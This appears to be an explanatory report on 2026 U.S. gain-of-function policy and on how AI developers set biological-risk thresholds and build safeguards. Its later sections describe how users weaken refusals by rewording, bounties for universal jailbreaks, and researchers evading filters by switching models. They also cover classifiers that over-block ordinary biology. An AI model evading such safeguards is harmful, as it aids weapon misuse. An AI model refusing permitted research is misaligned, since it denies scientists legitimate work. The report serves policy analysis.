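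These penalties cover failures to recognise an unexpected danger as well as deliberate concealment. A cautious university might therefore report too much, or discourage scientists from proposing borderline experiments.

The policy describes the panel as an "independent third-party" body, but the funding agencies set it up and may put government officials on it. Members must have no conflicts of interest, which provides some protection. Reason points out that biosafety advocates want public oversight outside the department that pays for the research, which would require action by Congress. Senator Rand Paul has introduced several bills to create a body for this purpose.

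The agencies had until 18 October 2026 to establish the panel and until 17 November to issue guidance. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to put their own procedures in place. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects the agency has already flagged stay on hold until both the panel and the guidance exist. Harvard Medical School was still advising institutions to watch for the guidance in a list that includes notices from as late as 16 November.

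### Designs on a computer and organisms in a laboratory

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including building models and using them to design new biological agents, unless it involves an entity of concern. If a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent based on computational work, the ordinary gain-of-function rules apply.

Suppose a university team with an NIH grant uses a biological AI model to suggest changes to an animal virus. The model predicts that one altered version could infect a species that the natural virus cannot. The team compares the designs and writes a paper about the model's accuracy, but doesn't make any of the viruses. The policy does not prohibit NIH from funding this project, even if one of the designs would be dangerous to make.

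Suppose the team then applies for a second grant to make the altered virus and test the prediction. The experiment is meant to change which species the virus can infect, which is one of the seven outcomes, so NIH may not fund it if the resulting virus could, for example, devastate livestock. If the change in host were a possible side effect rather than the aim, the proposal might count only as potential dangerous gain-of-function research and go to the review panel. The same rules would apply if the team had worked out the changes without AI.

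If an institution of concern did part of the computer-only project's modelling abroad, federal money could not support that research, even though nobody planned to make a virus.

Building an AI-generated design does not automatically trigger the ban either. The bacteria-killing viruses that researchers reported in *Science* in 2026 probably count as biological agents, because the policy's definition includes agents that harm any "living organism". But viruses that harm only *E. coli* would presumably not affect society seriously enough to meet the second part of the test.

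The policy tells scientists to consider the risks of hazardous information, but it does not stop a federally funded team from producing a dangerous design as long as the work stays on a computer. There are good reasons to restrict only physical work, since computational biology supports vaccine and drug research and a design may not function when someone makes it. But a design can be copied and sent to another laboratory, including one without federal funding.

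OSTP's response is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology. The policy does not set a meeting schedule for the group or give it power to stop a project. It also does not cover an AI company that receives no federal life-science money, even if its model can produce the same designs.

### Research without federal money

The U.S. Government concedes in the policy's first footnote that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations. A working group will explore new laws or regulations, including for privately funded research. More than a year earlier, Trump had asked for a strategy on research conducted without federal funding.

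In the meantime, the policy has some influence over privately funded research at universities. An institution that receives federal life-science funds must look for dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research paid for by others and report it to its main funding agency every year. But the policy only "strongly encourages" the institution to make plans for stopping such work. It puts even less pressure on companies that take no federal money, encouraging them to adopt similar oversight and warning that failing to do so may affect their eligibility for future grants and contracts.

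A bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Executive Order 14292 Act of 2025* (2025), would give Trump's order the force of law in a single sentence. This would stop a later president from revoking the order, but it would not clearly restrict privately funded research. The order's immediate restrictions apply to federal funding, and for other research it mainly calls for a strategy. A ban on privately funded experiments would need its own definitions, penalties and enforcement agency.

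### Reasons and objections

The administration argues that the dangers of some experiments outweigh any likely benefit. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. VOA's *U.S. Ends Gain of Function Research*, a government editorial, argues that scientific progress must never come at the expense of public safety or national security.

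The policy's supporters include the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who wrote *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. He welcomes the end of federal support for experiments like those that altered bird flu viruses and for reconstructions of the 1918 influenza virus. He also approves of reviewing doubtful projects case by case, because no list can cover everything biologists might try.

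Critics worry that the definitions will cover useful research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but argues that ending some of the research in the policy's broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) had raised a similar concern about the 2025 order in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, went further, telling Reardon (2026) in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that she thought the policy was intended to "put a chill" on infectious disease research in general.

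Even Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long favoured tighter controls, has criticised the policy, telling Reardon that the ways agencies could apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". For instance, scientists may adapt a human virus to infect mice so that they can test a vaccine, which changes the range of species the virus can infect. Whether that counts as dangerous depends on how readily officials conclude that an accident could seriously harm society.

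Some of the wording adds to the uncertainty. The policy allows potential dangerous gain-of-function research after review, but says that a risk mitigation plan is not a plan for carrying out such research. It also calls for weighing the benefits of research that contributes to vaccines and treatments, without explaining how large a benefit must be to matter. Agency guidance could resolve much of this, so it is too early to say whether the critics' worst fears are justified.

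The pauses in 2025 give some support to their concerns. 虎嗅网 reports objections that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the paused antibody studies had no direct connection with a pathogen. Forty projects are a small part of NIH's work, but that number leaves out experiments that scientists decided not to propose. Nobody has a comparable count of accidents avoided, so neither side can yet show whether the limits do more good or more harm.

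The policy probably affects AI-enabled attacks indirectly. An attacker does not need a federal grant, but might learn from published experiments or use a model trained on their results. Restricting federally funded work could reduce the number of such results published in future, but it does not remove those already published.

### The staff behind the policy

Carrying out the policy will require staff, and the White House has lost many of its biosecurity specialists. By the end of Biden's term, about 30 people worked on a biosecurity team that coordinated federal agencies and gave scientific advice to senior officials, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which relays a Washington Post report of 17 August 2026. The number comes from three experts who had served in government.

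After Trump returned to office, his administration cut the White House biosecurity team, and at times nobody there worked solely on biosecurity. It also closed the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy and the National Security Council's health security unit. Reorganisations at the Department of Homeland Security and in the office of the Director of National Intelligence broke up teams that dealt with biological threats.

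The administration has since done some rebuilding. It reopened the pandemic office in the spring of 2026, after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In August, Politico reported that the White House had a new initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. A White House official told the Washington Post that the administration's commitment to addressing AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing" and that it was strengthening policies Biden had left too limited. The official did not answer questions about staffing, and no current headcount has appeared, so it is hard to tell how much of the lost capacity has returned. In September, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) still urged Trump to restore that capacity.

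The July policy requires the president's office to coordinate the agencies, approve all their implementation plans and convene the group that monitors AI. OSTP and the White House budget office can also audit the records of scientists' declarations. A shortage of qualified staff could therefore delay the guidance that universities need. NIH's paused projects cannot resume without that guidance.

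## What AI developers have promised, and the thresholds that trigger action

Federal policy relies mainly on promises from AI developers. Companies made some of these promises jointly and others individually.

### Three joint promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to have staff and outside specialists test new models before release, including for ways a model could make it easier to develop, acquire or use a biological weapon. The commitments did not specify what level of help would be unacceptable, or what a company had to do if testers found that a model provided it.

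Sixteen companies made safety commitments in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to state the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risk below that level. The Seoul text does not mention biology, so each company chose which dangers to cover. Anthropic still lists these commitments alongside its own policy.

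On 29 September 2026, Trump unveiled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign. The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to monitor its models in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". Each company must also have an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports.

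The accord is stronger than the earlier promises on who checks the work. But it sets no danger threshold and does not require companies to hold back a model, which was the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments. It also leaves each company to find its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling companies to police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write standards, and accepted that putting the measures into law might later make sense.

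None of the three promises is legally enforceable. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

### From a test score to a decision

The companies' own frameworks are more detailed. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and describes the principle behind it as "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeds a certain level of ability, called the capability threshold, the company must introduce stricter safeguards.

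OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a procedure of this kind in four main steps:

1. **Define the danger.** OpenAI tracks an ability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It then describes what a model would have to do to make that harm more likely.
2. **Test the model.** Automated tests cover the stages of a biological attack from the first idea to release. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached the dangerous level. Testers use a version that rarely refuses, and OpenAI treats the result as the least that a determined user could get out of the model.
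3. **Decide.** A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for more evidence, such as red-teaming or a laboratory study.
4. **Apply safeguards.** Staff list the ways the harm could happen and match each to a safeguard, with evidence that it works. The group recommends whether to release the model, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

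The third step requires the most judgement, because the group has to rely largely on question-and-answer scores and expert opinion. The Active Site trial showed that a high score isn't conclusive, and OpenAI's framework calls for a "holistic" judgement.

### What counts as too dangerous

The table compares the biological thresholds of five developers. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, and the entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe the frameworks those companies published in 2025.

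| Threshold | What triggers it | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Maintain or improve a set of protections called ASL-3, which includes filters, access controls and security against theft of the model |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | The model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could develop and use a novel weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers |
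| OpenAI, High | The model can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Have safeguards against misuse before outside release, and security controls during development |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle for a regulated or novel threat without human intervention | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
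| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | The model can help people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Strengthen security, and review the case for safety before release |
| Meta, High and Critical | High: the model significantly helps towards a catastrophic scenario. Critical: it uniquely enables someone to carry one out | High: do not release until safeguards reduce the risk. Critical: stop development and restrict access |
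| xAI | The model answers 1 in 20 or more of a set of restricted questions | Do not deploy until the rate is lower |

("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

By "counterfactual", OpenAI means that it counts only the difference the model makes. The baseline for its High threshold is someone with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The baseline for Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the dates keeps the standard from weakening over time. If developers compared each model with whatever was already available, including last year's chatbots, every new release would look like a small advance, even when the combined advance was large.

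xAI's threshold measures something different from the others. A model that knows a great deal about dangerous pathogens can pass as long as it refuses to answer. That is a reasonable test of a finished product, but it gives little warning of what would happen if someone got past the refusals. OpenAI tries to measure the ability underneath.

OpenAI would have to stop developing a model that reached its Critical level for biology, at least for a time, while Anthropic could continue past CB-2 with wider protections. Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the industry as a whole, under which a developer at CB-2 should make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to break the safeguards reliably or misuse a stolen model. This would probably require security near the fourth of RAND's five levels for protecting models. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard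 unilaterally.

### The decisions so far

The first important decisions were precautionary. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections although, according to gentic.news, it was uncertain whether the model had reached the threshold. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could operate software for its user, as High in biology. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards anyway.

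Anthropic judged in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold and could save even experts substantial time, according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the system cards that companies publish with new models. In June, the company concluded that the more advanced Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2, which covers novel weapons. It still introduced protections against both kinds of threat, so those against novel weapons were again a precaution.

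The June judgement on CB-2 is harder to interpret because Anthropic had rewritten the threshold in May. The old version covered models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams of attackers with expert support. The new version refers to substituting for world-leading specialists. Anthropic regards the new wording as a clarification, not a change of substance, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. But in August the company said its models might give the relevant attackers significant uplift while still falling short of the threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). On a plain reading, the old wording might have covered those models.

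There is a fair argument for the new wording, since plenty of software significantly helps a team of biologists. The harder question is whether a model can replace the few people the project would fail without. The revision also made little practical difference, because Anthropic applied extra protections anyway. Still, a threshold is meant to bind a company in advance, and it does this poorly if the company can rewrite it shortly before judging a more capable model.

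OpenAI made a newer decision on 30 October 2026, when it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that only approved organisations may use. It has the same trained parameters as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, but refuses fewer questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives the results of a test of knowledge about biological risks, for which the indicative threshold for High is 80 per cent:

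| | GPT-Rosalind-6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 9.4% | 29.2% |
| Correct answers, with refusals counted as wrong | 78.3% | 63.3% |

By this count, GPT-Rosalind-6 falls just short of the threshold. To correct for refusals, OpenAI also calculates a score that treats them as correct answers, which gives the model 85.0 per cent. The two models have the same parameters, so the 15-point gap between them presumably comes mostly from refusals, which is a good reason for the adjustment.

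With refusals counted this way, GPT-Rosalind-6 exceeded the High thresholds on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept it at High. OpenAI had more evidence for this decision than for the one on ChatGPT agent. However, it cautions that the tests measure specific abilities and do not fully examine whether the model could help cause biological harm. No OpenAI model appears to have reached Critical in biology. OpenAI announced its first Critical designation, for cybersecurity, in *Path to Astra*.

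Anthropic has since told investors, in its filing to sell shares to the public, that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully assist people seeking biological weapons. It added that its safeguards were imperfect and that people had bypassed them in some cases. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, quoted the filing in *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026). Companies have legal reasons to describe risks broadly in such documents, so the filing is weak evidence about the size of the danger. But it goes well beyond Anthropic's position in 2025, when the company was unsure whether its best model had reached even the lower threshold.

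### The dropped pledge to pause

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a promise that the current version lacks. A model that had passed a threshold needed the matching safeguards before release. More generally, the company had pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risk acceptable, regardless of what its competitors did. If the safeguards were not ready, it would have to pause.

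The rewrite of 24 February 2026 removed this pledge. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that the risk to society depends on every developer. In its view, if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

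Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it is still free to pause whenever it sees fit. It has promised to follow its recommendations for the industry in some circumstances if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Unlike the old policy, the new one requires it to publish safety goals and regular reports on risk. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in developing more powerful models, which is consistent with the view that restraint has to be collective.

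In biology, Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is strongest when rival models are about equally capable. An attacker needs only one model that will help, so a pause by one company protects few people if an equally good model with weaker safeguards is available elsewhere. The argument is much weaker when a company is ahead, because holding back the most capable model denies attackers help they cannot get elsewhere, at least until a competitor catches up. The old policy would have required Anthropic to pause in that situation if its safeguards were inadequate, whereas under the new policy it may pause.

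OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are fairly strict, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

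### Companies grade their own models

In February 2026, Anthropic published its first Risk Report, which reviewed the dangers from its models and the measures against them. In August, the company raised its assessment of the risk those models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors assess the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of flagged content. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the outside firms that supplied the contractors.

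Anthropic used another of its models to search the conversations, and flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with a sample of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but says that finding it is a reason to think other unknown faults are more likely.

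To Anthropic's credit, it published all this, and The Next Web found nothing comparable from a competitor. But the episode also shows that self-assessment can fail even when a company is honest. The February grade was wrong because the report overlooked the contractor platforms as a source of risk. An outsider might have asked about them, though perhaps not an auditor who saw only the company's documents.

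No independent reviewer has assessed these reports. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, has had the power to request an independent review, but it did not request one for the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) argued that it should at least do so next time. Anthropic did have its own model, Mythos 5, review part of the draft. The review found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic published the criticism. Publishing it was unusually open, but a review by the company's own model is hardly independent.

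Anthropic sets its own safety goals and judges whether it has met them. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways past its chemical and biological filters as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, based on a comparison it ran itself.

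OpenAI has had a different problem, which is updating its framework as fast as its models advance. In April 2025, the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, the highest threshold. It designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way by August, but *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026) still described the April 2025 version in late October. OpenAI did require stronger safeguards for Astra. But the same framework governs biology, so a model could also reach Critical in that field before OpenAI has revised the general rules for handling it.

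In August, the Russian technology site iXBT reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team and divided responsibility for biological and other extreme risks among other units (Darth Sahara, 2026, *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ*). The change may make it harder to tell who is accountable, though it does not necessarily weaken the work.

### What the thresholds leave out

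Most of the thresholds lack numbers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that it is unclear whether the High threshold means enabling 0.01 per cent of novices to create a threat or all of them. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" is unclear in the same way. If a future trial found that a model raised novices' success rate from 5 per cent to 10 per cent, neither framework would determine whether that was enough to cross the threshold. xAI's limit is precise, but it counts answers to restricted questions rather than measuring how much those answers help.

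The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* nonetheless argues that the stakes of biological misuse seem relatively low for models that a company can withdraw, because small-scale misuse would probably happen and come to light before anything larger. This is plausible for careless or unskilled attackers, but less convincing for a patient group whose first visible act is the release of a pathogen. It does not apply to open-weight models, which a developer cannot take back.

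Some attackers also fall between the thresholds. OpenAI's High level covers novices creating known threats, while its Critical level covers models that help experts develop new threats or that work alone. A model that does little for beginners but greatly helps a trained biologist reproduce a known pathogen would clearly meet neither definition. Anthropic's thresholds leave a similar gap between people with basic training and well-funded teams. Because so few trials have tested trained users, a company could have trouble noticing that its model had reached this intermediate level.

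Most small attacks also fall below the thresholds. An event on the scale of the 2001 anthrax letters would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm unless it caused enormous economic damage. OpenAI notes that its other safety measures cover lesser harms, which fall outside the framework's specific duties.

Even when a model clearly crosses a threshold, the company still largely decides how strict its safeguards are. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while continuing to bar sensitive subjects such as virology. This may well have been sensible, since a filter that stops ordinary biology hinders researchers, but outsiders cannot judge that from the threshold itself.

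gentic.news proposes adding intermediate warning levels. With a single line, a company that lacks conclusive evidence tends to record that its model has not crossed it, and better evidence may arrive only after release. An earlier level could require some protections on weaker evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI both did something like this in 2025, when they applied safeguards without being sure that they had to, but the choice was theirs.

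## How developers block misuse and admit vetted scientists

Once a model crosses a biological threshold, its developer has to protect it against misuse. A company has the most control over a hosted model, which runs on the company's own computers and which people use over the internet. The company can choose what the model learns, train it to refuse dangerous requests, check questions and answers in real time, monitor accounts, and report suspicious users to the authorities. Most of these safeguards do not cover an open-weight model that someone has downloaded.

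### What a model learns and what it refuses

Developers can start by removing hazardous material from the training data, as the developers of the model used to design the bacteria-killing viruses did. This limits what anyone can get from the model, including people who are good at getting around its refusals. But it also removes useful knowledge, because papers about dangerous viruses contain information relevant to vaccines, and a company can't easily restore the missing knowledge for a scientist it trusts.

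A general-purpose model may also be able to infer biological knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives some indirect evidence from distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. The company found that a model trained this way can help with dangerous biological work even when those answers contain little biology. The new model does not inherit the original's safeguards. Distillation differs from ordinary training and Anthropic gives no figures, so this is only a hint that data filtering removes less dangerous capability than one would expect.

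Companies also train models to recognise dangerous requests and decline them or give a limited answer. OpenAI trains its models to "safely handle dual-use biological requests", according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. Whether a model refuses depends on how it interprets the conversation, which users can influence through what they write. SecureBio's scientists could sometimes soften GPT-5.5's refusals this way.

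Refusals also stop people with innocent reasons for asking. GPT-6 Astra's 29 per cent refusal rate comes from a test about risky subjects, so the rate for everyday biology questions is presumably much lower.

### Filters on questions and answers

A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks exchanges separately from the main model. If a user gets the main model to treat a request as harmless, the classifier can still block the answer.

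Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how one of these systems works. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules for what to block and allow, and use it to produce examples for training a classifier. If the classifier detects a restricted request or a harmful answer on Claude Fable 5, a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, responds instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

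Even an accurate classifier will raise many false alarms, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose users ask a million biology questions, of which 100 are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95 of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag about 10,000 harmless questions, which is more than 99 per cent of all the questions it flags.

Anthropic deliberately blocks requests that are very likely harmless but resemble dangerous ones. This safety margin adds to the false alarms, and when Fable 5 came out it covered almost all biology. The August update was meant to let through everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework, and it cut fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's tests.

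Anthropic did not publish how many of the remaining fallbacks are false alarms, or what share of dangerous requests the classifier misses. The company says only that the new version would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. The 85 per cent figure is good evidence that ordinary users face fewer interruptions, but it does not measure how well the filter stops an attacker.

### Watching accounts

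Classifiers are bad at recognising a harmful project spread over weeks of ordinary-looking questions. Investigators who can examine the whole account are more likely to spot it. Google DeepMind has such a team, led by Dawn Bloxwich, which reviews suspicious activity across the company's models.

Monitoring reduces users' privacy because investigators need records to examine. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps data for 30 days by default from its Mythos models, the most capable it offers for biology. Anthropic is also developing a way to run automated checks on records that stay in a customer's own systems. That could matter to a drug company that wants to keep control of its unpublished research.

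In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases of biological research that it considered potentially dangerous. It believes that no private company had done this before. The people involved were working scientists, and their research had reached Claude in spite of the company's regional limits. Anthropic wrote that it does "not assert that they intended harm", and it withheld the names of their countries and institutions. The safeguards had mixed results:

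| Research | What happened |
|---|---|
| A grant application for gain-of-function work on the chikungunya virus, planned at a military institute | The classifier blocked every exchange about the application |
| A study of how bird flu adapts to mammals | Classifiers confined the researcher to two weak models, which gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis |
| A grant application to study poxvirus genes that suppress the immune response | Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
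| A catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing new molecules from them, aimed at painkillers and other drugs | Claude helped largely unimpeded |
| The redesign of several toxins for a national research programme | Claude helped largely unimpeded |

The first two cases suggest that the classifiers work on the subjects Anthropic designed them for. But blocking the chikungunya application did not stop the research. The scientists were customers of a commercial platform that served dozens of life-science researchers and used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days, and Claude later gave editorial help with the results of that research. One company's filter is therefore a weak barrier to a determined institution as long as another capable model will answer.

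The classifier allowed the poxvirus request because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's defences. Opus 5 also takes over when Fable 5's classifier blocks a question, so the user gets a less able assistant that can still draft a virology grant application.

Anthropic says the classifier let the venom and toxin work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. No filter could have established whether a new compound would end up as a medicine or a poison, and the scientists may not have known either. Anthropic cites the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

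Outsiders cannot check how worrying these projects were, because only Anthropic has seen the conversations. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it regards as adversaries, and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not claim that the cases show an imminent threat. They are decent evidence that state-supported scientists evade the rules to use American models, but they provide no evidence that anyone has built a weapon with one.

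### Telling the authorities

After the chikungunya investigation, Anthropic gave its findings to government authorities and to the other AI companies affected. It has not said what any government did with them. A referral could be more useful than closing an account, because only the authorities can inspect a laboratory or question the people in it. Anthropic expects law enforcement to act only in the most extreme cases.

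A mistaken report could harm a scientist far more than a blocked question would. Anthropic says naming the researchers or their laboratories could expose them to harm, which is one reason the public version has so little detail.

### Paying people to break the safeguards

When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in 2025, it interpreted the standard as requiring them to withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" a model. The obvious way to test this is to have people try persistently to misuse the model.

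OpenAI offers rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole set of questions. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, offered $25,000 to the first person whose prompt, entered in a new chat, got answers to five biosafety questions without triggering the company's moderation.

OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), published in July, doubled the reward to $50,000 and turned the competition into an ongoing private programme covering GPT-5.6 and later models. Partial successes may earn smaller awards. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

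Paying most for general failures makes sense because a biological project has many steps, and an attacker whose trick works on only one of them gets stuck at the next. But a patient attacker could look for a different trick at each step, and OpenAI learns less about that risk from a contest built around a single prompt. Confidentiality stops successful attacks from spreading, but it also hides the results from the public. OpenAI did not say in July whether anyone had won the earlier reward. The offer shows that the company is looking for weaknesses, but without results it is not evidence that the safeguards hold.

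Developers also hire specialist evaluators such as SecureBio and Red Queen Bio, but they don't always disclose an outside assessment of biological risk. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, found that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders a near-final version to review for several other dangers, such as autonomous behaviour. The critique recommends an independent assessment because Anthropic's own judgement relied largely on subjective evidence.

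### What biologists lose

Researchers complain that these safeguards obstruct legitimate science. Anthropic promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery, but at launch the company routed biology questions to a weaker model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers, not specifically biologists.

The companies largely accept the complaint that their safeguards hinder legitimate research. Anthropic wrote in August that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development", because it still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. OpenAI says in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

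Better filters can solve only part of this problem, because some useful research involves dangerous organisms or substances. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by starting with components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. A classifier that allowed all such work would also allow requests from someone who described a weapon as a medicine.

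Anthropic defends the wide block at launch by arguing that refining the classifier first would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including programmers and others with no interest in biology. It also argues that even occasional misuse in biology could be catastrophic, while a blocked researcher still gets an answer from a weaker model.

The safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly outside biology. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and they scored 74.6 and 75.3 per cent on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The scores are averages across several sciences, so they are a poor measure of how much the safeguards hinder a virologist, who could find the main model unavailable for most of a day's work.

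Whether the safeguards are worth their drawbacks depends on how likely misuse is. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said in a Financial Times article that The Irish Times reprinted that there was not yet a scientific consensus on the level of risk, but that scientists and policymakers were unprepared for threats.

### Access for vetted scientists

Companies mainly accommodate biologists through vetted access. Filters can screen requests only by their wording, so companies check the scientist and their institution beforehand, then relax the filters for those they approve.

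OpenAI has two tiers of access for biology. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its ordinary models, and an organisation that needs more can apply for GPT-Rosalind, a specialised line. For the ordinary models, applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the proposed research must fit their institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine and drug development, public health, genomics and supervised teaching.

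Customers also take on duties under the terms, which refer to channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. Customers must tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse or unauthorised access, and OpenAI can suspend the service at its sole discretion. A pharmaceutical company probably has most of these arrangements already, but a small laboratory may not, so vetting could widen the gap between large institutions and everyone else.

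Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser restrictions on biology. These professionals can use Mythos 5.2 for work that Anthropic restricts on Fable, such as protein design. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent in a 24-hour test of designing proteins that attach to a target. Google DeepMind also vets users for access to advanced abilities, according to The Irish Times.

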